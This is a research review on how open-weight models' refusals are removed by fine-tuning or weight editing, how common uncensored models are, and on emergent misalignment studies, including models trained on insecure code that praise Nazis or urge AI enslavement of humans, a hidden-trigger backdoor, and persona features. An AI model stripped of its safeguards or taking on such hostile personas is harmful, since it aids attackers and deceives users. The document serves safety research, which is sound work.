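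Anthropic's team did that removal by editing the model's weights directly rather than by fine-tuning, which is possible because refusing depends on a fairly simple pattern inside the model. The work took about 2,200 hours of GPU time, or roughly $4,400. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, refusals fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and the model did no worse on science questions. The team estimated that people who had done it before would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200.

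| Date | Model and source | Method | Cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Qi and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples | Under $0.20 | 1.8% harmful answers | 88.8% harmful answers |
| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B (Lermen and colleagues) | LoRA fine-tuning | Under $200 | 78.9% refusals | 0.5% refusals |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (Wallace and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | Not given | Not given | Nearly 0% refusals |
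| February 2026 | 15 models with 7 to 20 billion weights (Microsoft) | Reinforcement learning on one prompt | Not given | Not given | Weaker safeguards in all 15 |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Fasano and colleagues, as reported by Vonk) | Direct editing of the weights | About $4,400, or an estimated $1,200 with practice | Over 90% refusals | 2–12% refusals |

The 20 cents and the $4,400 in the table are prices for very different jobs, so they don't show that removing refusals has become more expensive. The 20 cents was OpenAI's fee for a tiny job on its own machines. The $4,400 was the price of a first attempt on a model so large that its weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware. Both sums are trivial for a company or a criminal group, and a teenager could afford the smaller jobs.

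The figures for after training also aren't exactly comparable, because each team used its own set of requests. GLM-5.3 still refused a few percent of them, but one test isn't enough to tell whether the model is sturdier or the method was just different. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published than successful ones. But these experiments span three years, several developers and models from 7 billion weights upwards, and none of the models kept its refusals.

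The US standards agency NIST assessed the previous model, GLM-5.2, and found that it may be harder to jailbreak with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST also said that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Researchers are trying to build open models that resist tampering, but ordinary safety training didn't make these models resistant.

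### How common are unfiltered models?

Instead of making their own unfiltered model, most people who want one can download somebody else's, usually from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 unfiltered models among more than 700,000 on the site, or about one in 60. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but a few very popular models make that average a poor guide to a typical one. The tenth most downloaded had over 2.5 million.

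Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, which other people had mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. Deleting an original leaves its copies in place, so the supply is hard to cut off. One account that had posted 936 of these copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the study, but the models still circulate through other accounts.

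Until late 2025, people published about 89 original models with refusals removed each month, and most of the methods required some knowledge of how a model works internally. In November 2025, a free program made it possible to remove refusals with a single command. Over the next four and a half months, the average was about 338 models a month, and by early 2026 more than half of new models were made with that program. The number of people or groups making them grew from about 640 to over 1,055, though 61% of them published only one.

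These figures are rough. Garcia and colleagues used keyword searches and had a language model sort the results, but no human checked its accuracy. They also missed private collections and other hosting sites. The two studies used different definitions and methods, so the difference between their totals doesn't reliably show a trend. Both put the number of unfiltered models, including copies, at around ten thousand.

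Models labelled "uncensored" don't always comply with unsafe requests. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

The same team looked for software built on unfiltered models and found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. Another 92 projects were for sexual role-play or stories. The team classed a quarter of all the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

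Some companies sell access to unfiltered models, so customers don't need a powerful computer or technical skill. One service commissioned an unfiltered version of a model by the French company Mistral and reports that it refuses 2.2% of requests. The service charges 20 cents per million input tokens for an unfiltered model and 50 cents for one aimed at role-play. Volunteers have since posted 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model, which people can run for free.

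Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026. The company's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or produce malicious code, and in October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks. Other models with similar advertising stayed up, and the company didn't answer questions about the difference. The rules are open to interpretation, since a model without refusals may not have been designed for a specific purpose. The developer of one program that removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that it only "turns a model into an answering machine".

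### Is a model dangerous once it stops refusing?

The developer has a point about motives. The experiments in the table measured a drop in refusals, not harmful aims, and a person supplied every harmful request.

How much a compliant model can help such a person do harm depends on the model's knowledge and skill. The gpt-oss study is the best test of this because, besides removing refusals, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on specialist biology material, gave it a web browser, and separately trained it on hacking challenges.

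One biology test consisted of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Experts scored about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, but after the extra training removed its refusals, it beat the experts. A safety test of the released model would have missed this ability.

But the model was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built a dataset to improve that skill. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, one of the company's closed models at the time, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. The two were about equal on a set of outside tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)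 reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

In the hacking tests, gpt-oss was limited by a lack of ability. The original model never refused any of the tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training it on 264 practice challenges brought at most a slight improvement. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, it never succeeded without hints. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early.

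OpenAI was testing its own product before a release it wanted to make, so it had a reason to welcome these results. But Wallace and colleagues were fairly open about the study's weaknesses. Their training data were limited, most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and a determined attacker might go further by teaching the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warned that small open-weight models could eventually reach the "High" level if progress continued.

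Careless removal can also damage a model's answers, which would make it less dangerous, though the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Qi and colleagues found that longer training on Alpaca didn't keep raising the number of harmful answers, and they suspected that overtraining had made the model worse at answering in general. Wallace and colleagues had to adjust their settings to preserve the model's ability. But Lermen's team and Anthropic's both removed most refusals with no measurable loss of ability, so attackers can't be relied on to damage the model by accident. The thousands of amateur versions online probably vary in quality.

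Removing refusals matters more for GLM-5.3 than for gpt-oss, because GLM-5.3 can do much more. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a complete working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release as too dangerous, succeeded in 56. Vonk also describes a researcher who had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Refusals are one of the few things that stop an ordinary criminal from using a model like this for a serious attack, and removing them costs a few thousand dollars.

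Anthropic competes with Zhipu and doesn't release its own weights, so raising the alarm also serves its own interests. But NIST's evaluation centre had reached a similar view of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier, calling it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work. The centre placed it about four months behind the best American models.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open-weight models. It is some evidence against the direst predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims of a cyberattack often can't tell which program wrote the code. Modified versions of the model were online within days of its release, and the people who downloaded them still have them.

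## Does a change of tone alone weaken refusals?

People who remove refusals on purpose train the model to comply with harmful requests or edit its weights directly. Someone who only wants a chatbot that swears does neither, so its refusals might survive. Testing this requires training data that changes only the model's tone, and a set of harmful requests to try before and after training.

Nobody seems to have published a full test of whether a rude tone alone weakens a chatbot's refusals. The closest experiment changed only the chatbot's manner but didn't measure refusals, and the researchers who measured refusals had made their chatbots warm instead of rude.

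Any such test also needs a comparison model, which would be a second copy of the chatbot trained on the same answers in an ordinary voice. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken safeguards without any change of persona, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* notes. If a chatbot refuses less after learning to swear, the comparison would help show whether the cause was the swearing or just the extra training.

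### A model trained to swear

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025) is a forum post by an independent researcher who had noticed that chatbots avoided swearing even when told to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant, and swore only when asked directly. Swearing therefore breaks a habit companies train into chatbots, but most people wouldn't call it immoral.

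The researcher had Llama 3.1 8B write factual answers about topics picked at random from Wikipedia's article titles. Another language model rewrote them with frequent swearing while keeping the facts. Two models then checked each rewritten answer and rejected any with other faults, such as added speculation, insults aimed at the reader or contempt for a culture. About 2,000 answers passed both checks. One copy of Llama trained on these, and another trained on the plain originals. (The plain set also kept the answers whose rewritten versions had failed, so the two sets didn't match exactly.)

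Both copies then answered open-ended questions that researchers use to look for emergent misalignment. In one, the user is bored, and in another, the user offers to grant the model a wish. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100 (totally aligned), and the researcher read the swearing model's 75 lowest-scoring answers. Ten were clearly malicious, two were selfish but not malicious, and the other 63 were neither. The researcher reported no malicious answers from the copy trained on plain text.

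In one of the nastier answers, the model wished for the user to track down a woman who had left the model, and described her in degrading sexual terms. Other answers were just odd. The model wished for an FBI file about the rock band The Doors, for instance, and said that as ruler of the world it would introduce a global minimum wage. The researcher thought all the answers were in character for someone who swears a lot. Even the harmful ones sounded like an obnoxious person, whereas models trained on insecure code had sounded like cartoon villains.

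The checks were supposed to remove insults aimed at the reader, but the trained model still insulted a user for being bored. Unless the checks missed some insults, the model seems to have learned an attitude that often goes with swearing, as well as the vocabulary.

This is weak evidence about how often such a model turns malicious, because the 75 answers were the worst ones, not a random sample. One person did the rating, and family members checked only ten of the decisions. In *megasilverfist's shortform*, the same researcher later compared the internal changes in several misaligned models and found that they fell into distinct clusters. But the comparison mostly used one training run per dataset, and another forum user warned that runs can differ a lot by chance.

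The bigger problem for judging refusals is that the questions about boredom and wishes weren't harmful requests, so a good answer didn't require a refusal. The experiment suggests that training on swearing can occasionally produce hostile answers, but it doesn't compare refusal rates before and after training.

### Judge models mark down swearing

The experiment also exposed a problem with measuring the safety of edgy chatbots. The first judge model gave low scores to harmless answers just because they contained a lot of swearing. It gave 10 out of 100 to a foul-mouthed description of the Svalbard seed vault, an Arctic store of crop seeds.

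The researcher switched to a different judge and told it that swearing doesn't count as misalignment if the message is helpful and harmless. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The new judge did fairly well when swearing was the only difference between two answers, but worse when the answer was also gruff or sassy. It gave the reply to the bored user a score of 0, although apart from the insults the reply only asked what the user was bored with and offered to help.

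The judge marked all 75 answers as misaligned, but a human reader objected to only 12. Phrase matching can also mistake safe answers for unsafe ones, for example by missing a refusal like "Not a chance, genius". Either method can make an edgy model seem less safe than it is, so people need to read at least some of the answers.

### Harmless answers about excrement

Another forum post, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), describes a half-joking experiment that took its author an afternoon. The author had Claude write 200 short, correct answers related to excrement, such as advising someone with a new cat to buy a litter box. A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in them. The author then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on these answers.

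The author then asked the original and the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, putting each question to each model 200 times. A judge model rated the answers for harmfulness and coherence, and the author discarded the incoherent ones. Harmful answers were rare, but the fine-tuned model gave them more often than the original did. For example, it expressed a wish to hack into government systems and encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products, which can release poisonous gas.

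The post has charts but no percentages. One reader commented that the average harmfulness score had hardly changed. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the original study of emergent misalignment, pointed out that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers on such questions. The author responded by training a control model on the same questions with normal answers, and it gave fewer harmful answers than the excrement model.

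The control wasn't quite fair, though, as the author acknowledged. At the start of training, the loss was about 6 on the excrement answers and about 3 on the normal ones, and in both cases it fell to about 1. If these figures are averages per token, the original model gave a typical token of the excrement answers a probability of

$$e^{-6} \approx 0.25\%$$

compared with about 5% for a typical token of the normal answers. Training had to change the model much more to make the excrement answers likely, and this larger change could have caused some of the harm.

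A reader then rewrote the excrement answers in mystical language about the oneness of all things, describing a farmer spreading manure, for example, as consciousness fertilising itself. The rewritten answers were even less likely under the original model, with a starting loss of about 7, but they caused less misalignment. So crudeness may matter as well as how unusual the answers are. However, this was one informal test and, like the profanity experiment, it didn't measure refusals. The excrement data also changed the subject of the answers more than their tone.

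### Warmth training lowered accuracy but not refusals

The best-controlled study of tone trained models to be warmer rather than edgier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations as if a close friend were speaking, keeping the content and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

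On average, the warm models were 7.4 percentage points more likely than the original models to give a wrong answer across four tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. The warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning that they more often agreed with users' false beliefs. When a user stated such a belief, their error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models.

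Yet the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. The team tested them on AdvBench, the older set of harmful requests that Lermen and colleagues had also used, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer complied or showed willingness to comply. Two team members also rated 235 of these answers by hand, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They agreed with each other on 98.3% of the answers, and GPT-4o agreed with each of them on 91.9%.

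The refusals probably survived because the training data included many examples of a friendly chatbot saying no. The researchers sorted the original conversations into six types, one of which was refusals, and sampled equally from each, partly to avoid accidentally training the models to stop refusing. GPT-4o then rewrote the refusals in a warm voice along with everything else.

The study shows that a model can take on a new tone and keep its earlier refusals, at least when the training data contains examples of both. It doesn't show whether the refusals would have survived without the refusal examples, because the team didn't train a version without them.

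Warmth may have changed how the models declined harmless questions. Ibrahim and colleagues counted stock refusal phrases in the answers to the accuracy tests. On medical questions, the original Llama 70B used such phrases in 633 answers and the warm version in 50. But Mistral Small's count rose on all four tests, including from 94 to 261 on the test of common misconceptions. Some of this could be a change in wording, since a warm chatbot may decline without using a stock phrase.

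The team also trained some models to be cold, meaning brief, direct and emotionally neutral. These models were about as accurate as the originals, and the cold Llama 70B was more accurate. This shows that fine-tuning on these conversations didn't by itself cause the warm models' errors. The cold replies contained no insults or sarcasm, so the results don't show that an edgy chatbot would be more truthful than a warm one. The team reported harmful-request results only for the warm and original models.

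### Empathy training that did weaken refusals

Cheung and Yang (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned four small models on several kinds of emotional conversation and tested them with 300 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about 30 refusal phrases.

EmpatheticDialogues is a dataset of conversations in which people respond to each other's feelings. After Qwen2.5 7B was trained on 1,431 examples from it, the model's attack success rate rose from 40% to 75%. The rate also rose for two of the other models, but fell from 94.3% to 89.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

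Llama's result is weak evidence about the effect of empathy, because the model refused hardly anything to begin with. Cheung and Yang describe it as having minimal safety training. They may have used the base model, since their name for it lacks the chatbot version's "Instruct" label.

They then repeated the warmth experiment more directly, using conversations from the same public collection as Ibrahim and colleagues and the same instructions to make the chatbot's replies warm. This time the attack success rate rose for two models and fell for the other two.

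| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| None (original model) | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94.3% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Conversations with disagreeable users | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.3% |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| None (original model) | 40.3% | 60.7% | 38.0% | 95.7% |
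| Warm replies | 49.0% | 36.0% | 51.7% | 56.3% |
| Disagreeable users, original replies | 35.7% | 32.3% | 18.0% | 22.3% |
| Disagreeable users, warm and calming replies | 41.3% | 26.7% | 42.3% | 27.7% |

The same kind of warm rewriting therefore left refusals unchanged in one study, but in the other it increased them in some cases and decreased them in others. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Cheung and Yang used smaller models and trained them harder. They also say their source data contained no explicit refusals, although they sampled it in a similar way to Ibrahim and colleagues, who deliberately included some.

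The measurements are also noisy. The original Qwen model, with no further training, had an attack success rate of about 40% in the first two experiments but 51% in the third, which used mental health conversations. One result also reversed on a second set of 265 requests, many of which used jailbreak tricks. Warm replies raised Qwen's attack success rate by about nine points on the first set, but cut its rate of harmful responses from 78.5% to 32.1% on the second.

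Phrase matching makes all these figures less certain. A warm model might begin with "I'm sorry" out of sympathy and then help with the request, which the program could count as a refusal. It might also decline so gently that the program misses it. Cheung and Yang give an example of a warm model that did comply, assuring a user who asked about torture that it was there for them and then describing methods, but one example can't show how often the program was wrong.

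A change of layout can weaken safeguards too. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on harmless answers in different formats and found that attacks became more successful in every case. List-style answers caused the largest increase, even when the harmful requests came in other styles, and a mixture of styles caused the smallest. A fall in refusals after persona training therefore wouldn't necessarily be caused by the new persona.

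### Rude users and polite chatbots

In Cheung and Yang's paper, models trained on low-agreeableness data gave in to fewer harmful requests. Low agreeableness is a personality psychology term for being sceptical, blunt and hard to pressure, which fairly describes many edgy personas. The paper's title could give the impression that a disagreeable chatbot is a safer one.

But in their second experiment, Cheung and Yang made the user disagreeable by rewriting the users' messages to be blunt and critical. They either left the chatbot's replies unchanged or made them warm and calming. The models learned from examples of a chatbot staying polite with a difficult user, and none of them learned to be rude.

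The researchers think this works because ordinary empathetic conversations nearly always pair warmth with agreement, so a model learns the two together. Conversations with difficult users break the pairing because the chatbot has to stay friendly without simply going along. If they're right, the result depends mainly on whether the training data contains examples of the chatbot holding its ground. A rude chatbot could learn from such examples too, or it could learn to comply from data in which a sarcastic character mocks every request and then carries it out.

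Cheung and Yang's results only partly support the method. They write that the full version, with disagreeable users and calming replies, improved both safety measures on all four models. In their figures, however, its attack success rate on SmolLM3 was 42.3%, lower than with ordinary warm replies (51.7%) but higher than the original model's (38.0%). The version with unchanged replies had the lowest rate on three of the four models, but it didn't reliably make the chatbots warmer, which was the purpose of the training.

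### Good behaviour in the wrong place

Harmless training data can also make a model behave badly without affecting its refusals. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on answers endorsing behaviour that was reasonable in its setting, such as farmers choosing breeding animals by sex or researchers keeping their data so that others can check it. They then asked the models about similar choices in settings where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as choosing employees by sex or keeping app users' private data.

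The models often carried the behaviour over. For each subject, the team used 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions, and used a judge model to identify misaligned answers.

| Training data | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex | Equality between men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
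| Dangerous acts by animals or soldiers (Qwen models) | People's physical safety | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Dangerous acts by animals or soldiers (Llama models) | People's physical safety | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

The damage was mostly limited to the matching subject. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave more than 2% misaligned answers, so a general safety test could easily have missed the problem. Adding up to 4,000 examples of general safety data didn't reliably help on the privacy questions. Just 50 good examples about privacy brought the rate back to about its original level, but a developer would have to know in advance that privacy was at risk.

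The team had written its test questions to resemble the training questions, which made the confusion more likely. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A similar effect appeared with 391 examples from Dolly, the public collection of everyday instructions. These asked the model to pick between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. After training on them, models were more likely to name a group of job applicants to avoid.

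Bakman and colleagues changed what the models recommended rather than their tone, and didn't test whether the models still refused harmful requests. Their result is still relevant to edgy personas, because mockery is another behaviour that is fine in some contexts and harmful in others. A chatbot that learns to tease people about their bread might also tease someone who is suicidal. That is a guess, but a developer could easily check it, though a test made up only of harmful requests wouldn't catch the problem.

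### The missing experiment

Tone and refusals are partly separable. Five models became warmer and kept refusing harmful requests, and their training data included refusals in the new voice. But three of Cheung and Yang's four models lost a good part of their refusals after training on EmpatheticDialogues. A reasonable guess is that the loss from training a rude voice would depend more on whether the examples include refusals, and on how intensive the training is, than on the swearing, but the existing experiments can't confirm this.

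A proper test would begin with one set of ordinary conversations, including some refusals. A language model would rewrite the chatbot's replies in a rude, a neutral and a warm voice, and people would check that each version kept the same content and still refused where the original did. Researchers would then train copies of several models on each version, repeating each run with different random seeds. The neutral copies would show how much of any change came from fine-tuning itself. Repeating the experiment without the refusals would show whether models need them in the training data to keep refusing.

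All the copies would then face the same harmful requests. To keep the swearing from affecting the scores, another model could put each answer into plain language before the judge sees it, and people could compare a sample with the originals. The number of requests matters as well. If two models each comply with about 40% of 300 requests, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

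$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{300}} \approx 0.08$$

or eight percentage points, before counting the variation between training runs. Detecting a small effect of rudeness would take a thousand requests or more.

If the rude copies lost more refusals than the neutral ones, the rude tone itself would be part of the cause. If both lost the same number, the cause would be the extra training, and developers could give a chatbot an edgy voice with the same precautions they take for any other fine-tuning.

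## When does an edgy persona become a hostile one?

Training on swearing produced a few malicious answers, but the best-known cases of a chatbot turning hostile came from data with no swearing or sarcasm. Those training answers looked like ordinary help but were bad for the user in a way the user probably wouldn't notice.

### Training on insecure code

This is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple Python code. The user seems to be a beginner, and the chatbot supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the study, Evans calls this malicious because the user might use the code.

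Nature published a later version of the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, whereas the original model rarely did. It also gave surprising answers when the researchers asked about other things, such as humans and AIs. In some answers it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and in others it praised the Nazis or gave dangerous advice.

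How often the trained model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the well-known rate of 20% comes from eight questions the researchers had selected. The original GPT-4o scored 0% on those questions. On 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was 6%. Fortune (2025) reported that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model.

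The team also trained a comparison model on secure code, and it showed no misalignment. They trained another on the same insecure code, but in this dataset the user asked for insecure code and gave a good reason, such as a class on computer security. That model showed almost no misalignment. The chatbot's answers were nearly the same in both insecure datasets, so the code itself can't explain the hostility. The datasets differed in whether the chatbot was deceiving someone.

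This educational control is the best evidence that models respond to implied intent, but the result may not hold for every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5 14B, a much smaller model, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

### Why would bad code lead to praise for Nazis?

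Evans's tentative explanation is much like Marks and colleagues' account of personas. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to secretly write insecure code, so each training step on such code can make the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could learn to be malicious only when writing code, but nothing in the data rewards it for behaving well elsewhere.

An idealised version of this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If each of *n* examples is *r* times as likely to come from a malicious author as from an honest one, then

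$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})} \times r^{\,n}$$

If the odds start at one to a million and *r* is only 1.01, about 1,400 examples would bring the odds to even. If the user is preparing a security class, an honest teacher is just as likely to write the code, so *r* is 1 and the odds don't change. Training doesn't follow this rule exactly. A model that did would be almost always malicious after 6,000 examples with *r* at 1.01, but GPT-4o was not.

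The same reasoning suggests that a correct training answer full of swearing should barely change the odds that its author is cruel, because a foul-mouthed friend could have written it just as easily. A cruel author is much more likely than that friend to mock a user's illness and then give bad medical advice.

Other data can cause the effect too. The original team produced it with lists of numbers that an "evil" model had written, including many 666s and 911s, but saw it only when the test questions used a similar format. They also trained a model that turned hostile only when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, so a tester without the trigger would find nothing wrong. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, showing GPT-4o many insecure examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, had no such effect. But later researchers did produce it with examples in a prompt.

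### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the malicious character inside the model. They first showed that emergent misalignment isn't limited to models trained on code. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every copy became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers didn't. One model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

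To see what had changed inside, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal signals into simpler parts called features. At a given point in the text, the signals form a long list of numbers *h*, which the autoencoder approximates as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here *b* is a constant, *d*ᵢ is the activation direction for feature *i*, and *a*ᵢ is how active that feature is. Only a few of the 2.1 million features are active at a time. The researchers trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pre-training because they suspected the relevant concepts had formed during that stage.

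They then put the same 44 questions to the model before and after fine-tuning and calculated how much each feature's average activity had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\text{after}} - \bar a_i^{\text{before}}$$

A feature might become more active without causing misalignment, so the researchers took 1,000 of the features whose activity had risen most and tested them by steering the original model towards them and the misaligned models away from them. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. They then read the texts in which each feature was most active to work out what it represented.

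The strongest feature described in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) was the "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Examples include a Nazi war criminal, a scheming character from fan fiction and a misogynist. When the team turned this feature up in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil villain. Turning it down almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but only partly reduced it in the one trained on bad legal advice.

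The change in this feature alone distinguished all the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones. The feature also became noticeably more active when just 5% of the training data was bad, even though the ordinary test still found no misaligned answers at that level. Steering is a crude method, though, because at strengths high enough to cause misalignment, some answers became incoherent or broke off.

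More evidence came from o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, the model sometimes referred in its reasoning to a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona" or an "edgy persona".

### What the sarcasm features mean for a sarcastic chatbot

Six of the ten features related to sarcasm. Three were plainly sarcastic (joke advice, satire and sarcastic dialogue in fiction), and three were more loosely related (mock lists of what not to do, ironic understatement and scathing reviews). In a large collection of real chats, the three plainly sarcastic features were most active when somebody had told the chatbot to be sarcastic. A chatbot like Marv therefore probably uses some of the same internal features as a misaligned model.

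That doesn't make Marv misaligned. Wang and colleagues chose these features because they caused misaligned answers when turned up about as far as possible without breaking the model's output. An ordinary sarcastic reply may activate them much less. The study also didn't include a model trained on sarcastic but correct answers like those in Marv's examples.

Sarcasm often means saying the opposite of what is sensible, which could explain much of the overlap. The joke-advice feature was most active on long passages recommending reckless schemes, and turning up the satire feature produced more factual errors. A model that learns to answer "Sure, why bother with a doctor?" learns bad advice along with the tone, and a user may take it literally. Models trained on absurdly wrong advice also gave more absurd or satirical answers than those trained on subtle errors, and one of the sarcasm features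 was more active in them. They may have learned the absurd advice partly as humour. Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones.

The content of the jokes probably matters more than their number. Training a model on correct answers in a sarcastic tone should do little to worsen its character. This fits the profanity experiment, in which most of the lowest-scoring answers were still harmless. Developers with access to a model's internals could check this by measuring the toxic persona feature before and after training a sarcastic voice.

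### Is the hostile character there before fine-tuning?

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that already exists, removing that character beforehand should prevent the misalignment. Nadaf tested this in July 2026 on Qwen2.5 14B. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal signals came from the description of the speaker. Across four subjects, the differences lay in much the same few directions, with 657 times as much overlap as random directions would have.

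Together these directions make up a "persona subspace". Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking the subspace, which means subtracting the part of the signals that lies in it:

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

The columns of *U* are the directions to block. With normal fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Blocking the subspace throughout training reduced this to 0%, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

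The drop to zero is less impressive because the model also failed to learn the bad advice in the training data, with its score for giving that advice falling from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent a reckless speaker, which would have left it with no bad advice to generalise from. Blocking the subspace after training removed only about a third of the misalignment. All the results come from one mid-sized model, and because it had already been through post-training, the experiment can't show that the character originated in pre-training.

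Nadaf also found that the persona directions overlapped only 18% with directions for style, such as formal versus casual wording. That is still over a hundred times the overlap expected by chance, so style and persona are related inside the model but mostly separate. Nobody has made the same comparison for rudeness or sarcasm, which might be closer to recklessness than casual wording is.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated OpenAI's approach on four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, August 2026). Training each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice led to misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusing, empathy and being an assistant became less active.

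Steering with a single feature could produce more misalignment than the fine-tuning had. Gemma 3 27B has a feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" chatbot, and turning it up made 62% of the answers misaligned, though the model sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. The best features in the other three models reached 35%, 25% and 16%. Only about a fifth of the features the team had picked as promising worked at all, and randomly chosen ones had almost no effect.

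### Human-written text was a poor teacher of hostility

To investigate where such features come from, Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for those that activated the harmful features most, and found many stories about villains, domination and abuse. The pages that activated sarcasm features covered many subjects and shared only a mocking tone.

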